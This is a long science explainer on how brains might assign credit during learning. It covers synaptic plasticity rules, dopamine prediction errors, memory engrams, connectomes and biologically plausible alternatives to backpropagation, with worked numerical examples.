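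Jeffrey Magee's laboratory found a different kind of plasticity partly by accident. Many cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, fire only when an animal is in one spot, called the cell's place field. The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper* describes the group's 2017 experiments, in which the researchers recorded the voltage inside single cells while mice ran laps on a treadmill. One cell stayed silent for ten laps, then on the eleventh began firing at a particular place on the track. Such changes often followed a plateau potential, a long surge of voltage in the cell's dendrites. By injecting current to cause a plateau, the researchers could create a place field where they chose.

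The team then reproduced the effect in brain slices, where they controlled both the input and the plateau. Five stimulations were enough to strengthen an input, even when it had been active seconds before or after the plateau. Drugs that blocked NMDA receptors or calcium channels prevented this strengthening. The team named the effect behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

A single naturally occurring plateau can be enough to give a cell a place field. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (2022) reports cells that stayed silent for about 23 laps on average and then acquired a place field in a single lap. Experimenters who induce place fields usually repeat the plateau about five times, and Madar and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably one injection produces a plateau.

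Plateaus can also move a place field. Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, induced plateaus in 24 cells that already had one. The new field usually appeared near the site of the plateau, and the old one weakened if the mouse had passed through it within a few seconds of the plateau. One explanation was that synapses weaken if the cell is already active when they receive a signal. To test this, the researchers artificially raised or lowered the cell's voltage, which made no difference to whether synapses strengthened or weakened. Their model instead makes the direction depend on how strong each synapse already is. In simplified form,

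change in w = a × (1 − w) − b × w

where w lies between 0 and 1, and a and b depend on how close in time the input was to the plateau. Suppose that a is 0.6 and b is 0.2 for inputs active at almost the same moment. A weak synapse at 0.1 then rises to 0.62, while a strong one at 0.9 falls to 0.78. For inputs active a few seconds away, suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.3. A strong synapse there falls from 0.9 to 0.64, and the old place field fades.

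This learning rule is among the most detailed worked out for a mammal's brain, but Milstein and colleagues inferred it from the voltage of whole cells and did not measure the strength of each synapse. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, gave independent support. They used light to activate single CA1 cells whenever a mouse reached a certain place in virtual reality, and the cells went on responding to that place. Both studies show that a cell's response to a place can change quickly, but they do not show that the animal has learned something it can use.

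The chemistry of this plasticity is partly known. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, found that it was severely impaired in mice with a mutation in the enzyme CaMKII, whose activity normally outlasts the calcium signal that starts it. That lasting activity might keep a synapse ready to change for several seconds. But *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* (2025) describes the biological mechanism as unclear. Kampa and Maffei (2026), in *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, ask whether this plasticity operates outside CA1, a region of the hippocampus. In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus learns faster than the cortex, so a rule found in the hippocampus may not apply to the cortex.

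### Several rules in one cell

Most measurements average over a whole pathway of synapses. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) instead followed single synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. They compared the apical dendrites, which extend from the top of a cell towards the brain's surface, with the basal dendrites around its base.

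On apical dendrites, a synapse was more likely to strengthen if its neighbours were active at the same time. On basal dendrites, it was more likely to strengthen if it was active when the cell itself fired, as Hebb would have expected. Those are correlations, but when the researchers blocked the cells from firing, basal synapses strengthened less and apical ones were unaffected, which suggests that the two parts of the cell follow different rules.

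An earlier study supported the same conclusion. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the outermost branches of the apical dendrites in the auditory cortex responded more to the sound, but the basal dendrites did not.

In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Takaki Komiyama overstates his group's finding when he says it fundamentally changes how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. A rule that strengthens a synapse along with its neighbours includes no information about whether the movement got better or worse, so that information has to come from something else. According to the university, the group is still investigating what a cell gains from having several rules.

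Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, studied credit assignment more directly. They chose one cell in a mouse's motor cortex and rewarded the mouse for changing that cell's activity, which mice learned to do within minutes. Because they had chosen the cell, they knew exactly which activity earned the reward. They mapped connections before and after learning by stimulating cells with light and recording which others responded. The changes were concentrated among cells that were active before a trial began. Comparing the maps locates some of the changes but doesn't show what signal selected them.

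Learning involves more than the small change in synaptic weight that Jordan had also asked about. Kampa and Maffei describe cells that change how easily they fire, that grow and remove contacts, and that switch the chemical they release. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) found that fear learning rearranged inhibitory synapses, which reduce a cell's activity. Nobody knows how much each kind of change contributes to a memory.

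### Dopamine as an error signal

Hebb's rule does not depend on results, so a brain that learns from reward needs another signal. A small group of cells in the midbrain may provide one by releasing dopamine across wide areas of the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the cells fired when juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

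This pattern matches a formula from machine learning for the error in a prediction of reward:

error = reward now + value of what comes next − value expected before

Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and the light's value starts at 0, because the monkey expects nothing from it yet. After each trial, the light's value changes by half of the prediction error when the juice arrives.

In the first trial, the error at the light is 0, because the monkey expects nothing before or after it. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the light's value rises to 0.5. In the second trial, the light raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 0.5, which is an error of 0.5. The juice is now half expected, so the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

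| Trial | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After long training, with no juice | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Richard Sutton published this method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. He and Andrew Barto had drawn on psychologists' experiments with conditioned animals, and they didn't need to understand dopamine first. In the mid-1990s, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and others connected the algorithm with Schultz's recordings, which helped neuroscientists to interpret what they had measured in the brain.

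Dopamine can also cause learning. Once rats know that a sound predicts sugar, they normally learn little about a light added to the sound, because they already expect the sugar. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine cells when the sugar came, and the rats did learn about the light.

A signal that arrives late still has to affect the right synapses. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018) reviews evidence that activity leaves a temporary chemical mark on a synapse, which a later signal can convert into a lasting change. In slices of mouse striatum, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014 that dopamine enlarged recently active synapses only if it arrived about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the input.

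Several recent experiments challenge the standard account that dopamine signals an error in predicting reward. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues reported in 2022 that when mice received sugar at unpredictable times, their dopamine response to it grew with experience. A prediction error should have stayed level or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that setting. They proposed that dopamine instead marks events whose causes are worth learning, and that animals look back from a reward to what came before it. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues found that dopamine affected how fast mice learned but did not act as the prediction error itself. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal in another part of the mouse striatum that tracked how unexpected an action was, regardless of the action's value.

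Defenders of the prediction-error account have replied with their own experiments. In 2025 Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues weakened the link between a smell and a reward by giving mice extra rewards without the smell. Once the researchers gave the prediction-error formula a better description of what the mice knew about the timing of events, it predicted the dopamine signals well, and better than Jeong's alternative did. This is a fair defence, but the formula becomes harder to refute if researchers can choose that description after seeing the data. Dopamine cells may also send different signals to different brain regions, in which case each group could be right about part of the system.

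Even a perfect prediction error would solve only part of the credit assignment problem. It sends roughly the same signal to very many synapses, so it could indicate that things went better than expected but not which synapses had helped. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, doubts that such global signals account for most credit assignment. In the cerebellum, which helps to make movements accurate, climbing fibres carry more specific error signals, each fibre to a few cells. Even there, researchers disagree about which combination of signals weakens a synapse, according to *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (2019). Researchers also dispute whether the cortex could send specific error signals back through several layers.

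### Cells that hold a memory

Other researchers have started from behaviour and looked for the cells that hold a particular memory. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT engineered mice so that cells in the hippocampus that were active during a chosen period became sensitive to light. The mice received shocks in a box during that period. Later, the researchers put the mice in a different box, which the mice had no reason to fear, and the mice froze when light was shone on those cells.

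The next year the group created a false memory. They labelled the cells that were active while mice were in one box, then reactivated them while the mice received shocks somewhere else. Back in the first box, the mice froze, although they had never been shocked there.

These experiments are strong evidence that reactivating certain cells can bring a memory back, but they don't show where the information is stored. Switching on the cells could trigger a memory held in their connections, in something inside them, or in cells further along. A mouse's freezing also reveals little about what it remembers, and fear of a box is much simpler to retrieve than the rules of a game.

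In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues directly tested the connections between neurons. They taught rats to fear a stimulus, using light to drive nerve fibres that lead to the amygdala, a region important for fear. A pattern of light pulses that weakens synapses removed the fear, and a pattern that strengthens them restored it, so synaptic strength controlled whether the rats showed the memory.

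A 2015 experiment from Tonegawa's laboratory complicates this. Tomás Ryan and colleagues taught mice to fear a box, then shortly afterward gave them a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The next day the mice didn't freeze in the box, and the labelled cells lacked the strengthened synapses that usually follow learning. But when the researchers activated those cells with light, the mice froze. Some of the information had evidently survived without the usual strengthening. The researchers think the pattern of connections between cells stored it, and that stronger synapses are needed for ordinary recall but not for storage.

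### The case against synaptic memory

The psychologist Randy Gallistel doubts that memory lies mainly in synapses. A foraging animal remembers quantities, such as how far it has walked and how long food takes to reappear, and does arithmetic with them. Gallistel asks how a synapse could store a number that the brain can later read back, since its strength depends on the combined effect of many past events and doesn't reveal the individual values. He suspects that cells store numbers in molecules inside them, perhaps in something like RNA.

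His best evidence is a 2014 experiment on timing, in which Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues trained single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating the fibres that lead to them. The cells learned to pause their firing at a delay that matched the training interval. Because the stimulation was uniform, its pattern held no information about when to pause, so the researchers concluded that the timing mechanism was inside the cell.

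Gallistel also points to the effect of spacing between rewards. In experiments that Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues first reported in 2023, mice that got a reward about every ten minutes learned a cue in around a tenth as many trials as mice rewarded about every minute, so both groups took about the same total time. A simple rule that adjusts a weight by a fixed fraction on every trial doesn't predict this. An animal that measures and compares intervals might behave this way, but so might one whose synaptic learning rate depends on the time between rewards.

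Language models weaken the objection to synapses as a store of numbers. They can recall dates and prices although no single weight contains one, because the answer depends on many weights acting together. A readable number therefore needn't be stored in one place, though this doesn't show that brains store numbers this way. Gallistel also has no confirmed molecular code, and no account of how a cell would write to it or read from it.

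The evidence could also support something in between. Soldado-Magraner, McDowell and colleagues propose in *A computational theory of short-term synaptic plasticity* (2026) that a synapse learns both how strong it should be and how its response should change over a rapid series of signals. In their simulations, such synapses could count and pick out particular time intervals. Most neuroscientists still place memory mainly in synapses, judging by a survey discussed later with the forecasts.

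### What wiring maps add

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a complete map of the nerve connections (a connectome) of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells and roughly 7,000 connections. The worm can learn, for instance, to avoid the smell of bacteria that made it ill. Forty years later, nobody can tell from the map what a particular worm has learned, even if its memories are in the connections.

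The map of the worm's neural connections doesn't predict very well how signals travel. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one by one and measured the responses in others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The results often differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to neurons they aren't directly connected to, and the map doesn't include these routes.

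Much larger maps have followed. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 nerve cells and more than 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the nerve cells while the mouse watched videos, so researchers could compare the cells' wiring with their activity.

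A wiring map can be very useful when combined with another source of information. Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the connections of the fly's visual system. They didn't know the strengths and timing of those connections, so they estimated them by training the network to detect motion. The network correctly predicted the responses of many real cells. But the estimates came from backpropagation, so the result isn't evidence of how a fly's brain would find these values.

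A map of the brain's synapses records their state when the map was made, and several learning rules can produce the same state. A large synapse in a mouse's motor cortex, for example, might have grown because it was active when the cell fired or because it was active at the same time as its neighbours, or it might have been large from the start. To tell which, a researcher would have to know the synapse's earlier size, what signals reached it and how it changed. Similarly, an engineer can't tell from an artificial network's final weights alone which training method produced them.

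A map of synapses might be enough to read out the content of a memory, even if it isn't enough to work out the learning rule. Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) advertises a journal club on the challenge of decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. The club chose to discuss Wright's study, which makes sense because someone trying to interpret a large synapse would want to know what makes synapses on that part of the cell grow.

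### Testing the methods on a computer chip

More data may not be enough if neuroscientists lack the methods to interpret it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. The researchers had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that recorded each one while the chip started three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

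First they removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for another 1,560 it stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. Each of these does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, that those games happened to need, so it isn't specific to a game, even if a researcher finds that only Donkey Kong stops without it.

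Next they looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some had strong, tidy responses, much like those of cells in the visual system, but none of the five they show directly helps set brightness. A method for working out which regions influence one another got some of the connections right, but it missed the influence that the accumulator, which holds results, certainly has on the chip's other registers.

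Searching for a few patterns that summarise all the activity worked better. This revealed the clock that keeps the chip in step and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but someone who knew only about them would not know that the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is not a brain. The chip has few spare parts, so removing one can stop it from working, whereas brains often cope with damage. The researchers could only observe the chip as games started up, but a neuroscientist would try to design tasks that isolate one operation at a time. The chip also doesn't learn, so the study doesn't test methods for finding a learning rule. It does show that these analyses can produce convincing results and still fail to reveal how a system works, even with perfect data.

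Jonas and Kording think the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. Dopamine is an example, because neuroscientists knew from the formula what to look for. They don't yet have a comparable formula for how an animal learns something that requires coordinated changes across many layers of the cortex.

### Established, disputed and unmeasured

Neuroscientists know more about individual synapses than Jordan's phrase "precious little" suggests, but the phrase is a fair description of what they know about how synaptic changes produce a complicated skill.

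Established:

- Synapses change strength with experience, and interfering with those changes can impair learning or remove a learned fear.
- A plateau potential can quickly create or move a place field in the hippocampus.
- Synapses on different parts of one cortical cell can follow different rules during learning.
- Dopamine cells respond to unexpected rewards, and activating them can cause learning.
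- Reactivating cells that were active during a frightening experience can make a mouse behave as if it remembers.

Disputed:

- Whether the timing rule from dishes and slices does much in a living brain.
- Whether dopamine signals an error in predicted reward, something else, or different things in different places.
- Whether lasting memories are stored in the strength of synapses, in the pattern of connections, or inside cells.

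Unmeasured:

- The full set of changes in any mammal's brain as it learns a skill.
- The signal, if there is one, that tells each synapse in the cortex whether strengthening it would improve the result.
- The change in strength of a single synapse in a living person who is learning something.

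## Whether brains could learn by anything like backpropagation

Backpropagation gives every weight in an artificial network a kind of signal that nobody has yet measured at the synapses of the cortex. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, called most of the new networks unrealistic in important respects in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). Quanta Magazine (2021) quotes him as saying "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation." According to *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019), he pointed out that errors would have to travel rapidly back along axons, the fibres that carry a cell's output away from it.

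The people who developed backpropagation didn't claim that brains learn this way. Jay McClelland, who worked with Rumelhart and Hinton in those years, says in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) that "no one ever thought it captured an accurate view of how the brain works". Since backpropagation was developed, researchers have mostly debated whether brains do something else with much the same effect.

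### What a hidden synapse would have to know

Take the unit that gave a player a 73% chance of winning, and put two hidden units between it and the board. Each hidden unit squeezes its weighted sum in the same way, giving an activity h₁ or h₂. The output unit's estimate, p, now comes from the sum

s = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

Suppose h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 0.6, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −1. Then s = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and p is 0.73 as before. The player wins, so p should have been 1.

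The output weights follow the rule for a single unit, with the hidden activities as inputs. For a weight wⱼᵢ, which runs from input i to hidden unit j, we have to follow the effect of a small increase through the network. It raises the sum at the hidden unit by xᵢ times the increase. That raises the unit's activity by hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) times as much, which is the slope of the squeezing function. The output unit's sum then changes by vⱼ times as much again, and the error falls by (1 − p) times that. Multiplying these together gives the update:

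change in wⱼᵢ = η × (1 − p) × vⱼ × hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) × xᵢ

Of these four quantities, only the incoming signal xᵢ and the activity hⱼ of the receiving cell are present at the synapse. The error (1 − p) arises at the output, and vⱼ is the strength of a different connection.

With a learning rate of 0.5 and an input of 1, the weight into the first hidden unit should rise by 0.043, and the weight into the second should fall by 0.032. Both synapses received the same input before the same win, but they have to change in opposite directions because one hidden unit raises the estimate and the other lowers it. A broadcast like dopamine's would therefore not be enough. With several outputs, the hidden synapse would need each output's error multiplied by the strength of the connection to that output, summed over all the outputs. With more layers, it would need the connection strengths along every path to the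 outputs.

A brain could learn without backpropagation by changing one synapse at a time and checking whether its performance improved. But *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* notes that calculating each weight's effect on the error numerically takes work that grows with the square of the number of weights, while the work for backpropagation grows in proportion to the number of weights. With a million weights, the numerical method is about a million times slower.

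### The standard objections

The best-known objection to the idea that brains learn by backpropagation is that the algorithm sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signals forward. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that chemical synapses pass signals in only one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections running back, with strengths that always matched the first. Stephen Grossberg raised this objection in 1987, and researchers call it the weight transport problem. The cortex has many connections running back from higher areas to lower ones, but nobody has found a mechanism that keeps their strengths equal to those of the forward connections.

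Errors also have a sign. The right answer may call for more activity or for less, and a cell cannot fire a negative number of times. It could signal errors by firing above or below some normal rate, but its firing already represents the board, so cells further on would respond to an error as if the position had changed. An artificial network avoids this confusion by working in separate forward and backward phases. *Learning efficient backprojections across cortical hierarchies in real time* (2022) points out that the network must also store every unit's activity between the two.

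Having to store activity makes timing a problem. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023) describes how each layer can't compute its output until the layers before it have finished, and how the weights can't change until the error comes back. If the player has looked at a new position by then, a synapse would multiply the error from the old position by the activity from the new one. The problem is worse for sequences, because the network has to run back through its record of everything that happened. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that cortical cells send all-or-nothing spikes, so the slope the formula uses is not well defined.

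These objections count heavily against the brain using an exact copy of backpropagation, but much less against it using a rougher signal that adjusts each synapse in a useful direction. Most of the proposed alternatives provide such a signal.

### Feedback without matching weights

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones. They replaced vⱼ in the hidden update with a fixed random number bⱼ, and the network still learned.

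This works because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. Suppose b₂ is +1 but v₂ is −1. The rule then wrongly strengthens the second hidden unit's inputs after a win and weakens them after a loss. Over many games, the unit becomes more active in winning positions than in losing ones. This makes v₂ start to rise, because the ordinary rule for v₂ increases it when the unit's activity goes with winning. Once v₂ is positive, its sign matches that of b₂, so the feedback is correct.

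*Biological credit assignment through dynamic inversion of feedforward networks* (2020) describes random feedback as sufficient for modest supervised problems, but it did poorly on a harder one. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several alternatives to backpropagation on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used networks that could not copy weights from one part of the image to another, because a brain can't. Networks trained with backpropagation named the right category for about 29% of test images, compared with about 7% for those trained with random feedback.

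Feedback weights that match only the signs of the forward weights work better. They would be enough to send the two hidden units in our example in the right directions, and Etter reports that this method has approached backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet in some cases. The brain could also learn its feedback weights, but *Biological credit assignment through dynamic inversion* points out that this gives it a second learning problem to solve alongside the first. *Learning efficient backprojections* solves the second problem by using noise in cells' activity to get information about the forward connections. All the weights change continuously, without separate phases, using only information available at each synapse.

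Target propagation sends back something different. Each layer receives a target for its activity, so a synapse has only to compare what its cell is doing with what it should be doing. The targets come from feedback connections that learn to run each layer approximately in reverse. In early versions the approximation caused trouble. Say a cell in the upper layer is at 0.6 and should be at 0.8, a cell in the lower layer that excites it is at 0.5, and the reverse connection turns 0.6 into 0.35 and 0.8 into 0.45. The lower cell's target is then 0.45, so it becomes less active when it should become more active. Difference target propagation corrects for this by using only the change:

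0.5 + (0.45 − 0.35) = 0.6

The target is now in the right direction, but in Bartunov's test, versions of this method still classified fewer than 2% of ImageNet images correctly. Etter reports that later refinements have brought its performance closer to that of backpropagation on image classification with networks of the same design.

### Networks that settle before they learn

Another family of methods removes the separate backward pass by letting activity flow both ways until it settles. The oldest are Boltzmann machines, which *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (2015) called probably the most biologically plausible method then known for deep networks. The paper also noted that they still needed equal weights in both directions and a way to synchronize two phases.

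Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, has the same needs but a simpler procedure. The network settles with the input fixed. Then something nudges the output slightly towards the right answer, and the network settles again. If β is the strength of the nudge, each connection changes by

(η/β) × (product of its two cells' activities after the nudge − the same product before it)

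For very small nudges, this equals the change that backpropagation would make. No cell has to send an error signal, because the error appears as a small shift in activity throughout the network. The first tests used handwritten digits. By 2021, Axel Laborieux and colleagues had reached about 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate error cells represent the difference between predicted and actual activity. The activities then adjust to minimize the total error, and each synapse changes in proportion to the error at the receiving end times the activity at the sending end, both of which are available locally. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that, under suitable conditions, these changes closely approximate those made by backpropagation. Whittington's *Theories of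 Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* presents such models as a challenge to the belief, held for thirty years, that backpropagation was too complex for a brain. *Brain-inspired Computational Intelligence via Predictive Coding* (2023) lists symmetric synapses among backpropagation's faults, but the standard predictive coding network also sends its errors back through weights equal to the forward ones. In 2024 Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding networks with a few layers could match backpropagation on small images, but deeper ones fell behind.

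Yuhang Song, Bogacz and colleagues argued in 2024 that the settling may be an advantage in its own right. In what they called prospective configuration, the network first moves to the activity it should have had, and then its synapses change to make that activity more likely next time. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the fish but hears nothing.

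Suppose that one hidden unit links the sight to both expectations, and that every activity and weight starts at 1. Backpropagation sends the hearing error back to the weight between the sight and the hidden unit and reduces it. The smell depends on that weight too. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight into the hidden unit and the weight from it to hearing both fall to 0.7, so

expected sound = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, expected smell = 0.7 × 1 = 0.70

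The bear has partly unlearned the smell of salmon because of its ear. In the settling network, with all errors counting equally, the hidden unit first falls to 2/3, a compromise between the missing sound and the smell. That leaves the smell prediction too low, so the synapse for smell strengthens while the other two weaken. With a learning rate of 0.75, which brings the sound down by almost the same amount,

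expected sound = 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50, expected smell = 0.75 × 1.17 = 0.875

This network retains more of what it had already learned. In simulations, Song and colleagues found similar advantages when examples came one at a time, when data was scarce, and when tasks followed one another. People learn well in these conditions and ordinary networks learn badly, so the idea deserves serious attention. Song and colleagues also reproduced several results from experiments on human and animal learning. But the networks were small, and they run slowly on an ordinary computer because their activity must settle each time they are given an example.

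*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes a method further from backpropagation. The network settles into a state influenced by both the input and the right answer, and a local rule then makes that state more stable. The method doesn't need equal weights in both directions and isn't designed to estimate a gradient. The network learned a deliberately tangled version of the handwritten digits, and Scardecchia leaves harder tests for later.

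*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reviews alternatives to backpropagation and concludes that each usually gives up some scale, accuracy, depth or generality to be more biologically realistic. Nobody has trained anything like a frontier language model with any of these methods.

### A circuit that builds its own feedback

Most alternatives to backpropagation start with feedback that somebody has designed. In work published in *PNAS* on 9 October 2026, researchers at MIT argued that a good model of the brain should have to build its own feedback. "The brain has to organize itself," Qianli Liao told Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*.

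A February manuscript from the same team gives the mechanism. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors*, use two streams of units, one carrying information about the image upwards and the other carrying errors down. Connections run within each stream and from each stream to the other, which makes four kinds. All four start out random and all four learn. The change in a forward connection is

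η × (feedback reaching the receiving cell) × (activity of the sending cell) − a small decay

This resembles Hebb's rule, but with the feedback in place of the receiving cell's own activity. The two streams can have different numbers of units, so no error cell needs a matching partner. The team proved that the forward update approximates backpropagation's update multiplied by a matrix the network has learned, provided that the links between the streams change slowly compared with the forward connections and some other conditions hold. The matrix can stretch or shrink the step in different directions, but it cannot point the step in a direction that increases the error.

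| Image collection | Backpropagation | Random feedback | Self-organising network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50.4% | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| STL-10 photographs | 41.0% | 39.3% | 41.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.2% |

Two ablations help explain these scores. When only the forward connections could learn, the network did about as well on CIFAR-10 as one with no nonlinearity. The largest single improvement came from letting the connections from the error stream to the forward stream learn too. Replacing the separate errors with one shared value for each layer made learning much worse.

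The table shows that the method can perform about as well as backpropagation on a plain, fully connected network. That is a weak baseline, since convolutional networks passed 95% on CIFAR-10 years ago. All the methods in the table score within a few points of each other, but random feedback also scored close to other methods on easy problems and then fell far behind on ImageNet. Dvořák, a Czech journalist, reports that the published model performed comparably to conventionally trained networks, but he gives no evidence about larger ones. The network is also only partly self-organised, because the researchers specify the two streams and a separate module at the top compares each answer with the correct label.

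A related paper, summarised by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, argues that circuits with two signals at each synapse compute gradients so naturally that the ability may be "extremely easy and common in nature". That would make it less surprising if evolution had found it, but the argument is mathematical, and researchers still have to check whether real brains do this.

### Teaching signals in living animals

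As recently as December 2024, *Self-Assembly of a Biologically Plausible Learning Circuit*, an earlier paper on the MIT circuit, said that no alternative to backpropagation had experimental support. The most likely place to find such support was in the dendrites of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. *Local processors* explains that the dendrites at the top and the base of these cells receive different inputs. If feedback arrives at the top and ordinary signals at the base, a cell could keep its teaching signal separate from its activity, which would answer part of the objection about phases and signs.

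It was hard to know what the signal should be, because when a mouse learns a normal skill, nobody can say which cells should become more active. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment published in *Nature* in February 2026 and described by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. They chose eight to ten cells in a mouse's cortex and connected them to a display and a supply of sugar water. To earn the sugar water, the mouse had to raise the activity of some of these cells and lower the activity of the others, which it learned to do within a week.

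The team imaged the dendrites and cell bodies throughout. As the mice learned, the two groups of cells received opposite signals at their dendrites. When the researchers interfered with these signals, the mice failed to learn. A single reward signal broadcast to all the cells can't explain the opposite signals, since it would have reached both groups alike. Harnett calls the result the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

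The experiment is strong evidence that such signals exist, but weaker evidence about where they come from. The chosen cells controlled the display directly, so they correspond more closely to output units than to hidden ones. The experiment did not test backpropagation's distinctive step, which is to work out a cell's error from the strength of its connections to other cells. Other methods, including random feedback and target propagation, also send different signals to different cells.

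Two other experiments in mice leave the role of the dendrites open. *Perirhinal input to auditory cortex supports memory-guided sensory perception* found that input from a region involved in memory became active on correct trials as mice learned to tell sounds apart, and that activity in the upper dendrites rose once the mice were expert. A signal that appears after learning may help an animal use a memory without having helped it learn. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action* examined dendritic activity as mice corrected a badly aimed lick. According to the paper, it is still unclear what credit calculations, if any, the dendrites make and how these relate to particular actions.

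Some brain circuits may learn without a separate error signal for each cell. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* reconstructed part of the circuit songbirds use to learn to sing and built a simulation from it. One input signals the current moment in the song, and another introduces random variation. If the variation arrives about 15 milliseconds after the time signal, it leaves a chemical mark on the synapses for that moment. When the song comes out better than expected, dopamine strengthens the marked synapses. This is like changing a network's weights one at a time and keeping the changes that help, except that the bird varies whole cells at a known point in the song, which makes the search much smaller. This method might be enough for learning a song, but it would be very slow for a deep hierarchy of visual cells.

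### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton used to expect that making artificial networks more like the brain would improve them. Late in 2022 he published one such attempt, the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on wrong examples. It was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well on several small problems. In the spring of 2023, as he left Google, he said that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's.

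His main reason was how much language models know for their size. He put the largest models then at no more than a trillion connections, about a hundredth of the brain's. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so its learning method must store more knowledge in each connection. He also pointed out that thousands of identical copies of a model can learn from different data and combine their changes, while people have to pass on what they know in sentences. He no longer thought people had a clear advantage in learning quickly, since a pretrained model can learn a new task from a few examples.

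The argument about copies is correct, but it concerns digital hardware. Being able to copy weights exactly would help any learning rule, and backpropagation would lose that advantage on hardware where no two machines were alike.

McClelland draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the method. He blames backpropagation for making AI systems learn slowly and need so much data. In his example, a model wrongly predicts "sugar" at the end of a sentence about John, who takes honey in his coffee. Correcting the error may make "sugar" less likely for everybody, and the model then needs many more sentences to undo the damage. He thinks a brain must have some way of finding the right connections to change.

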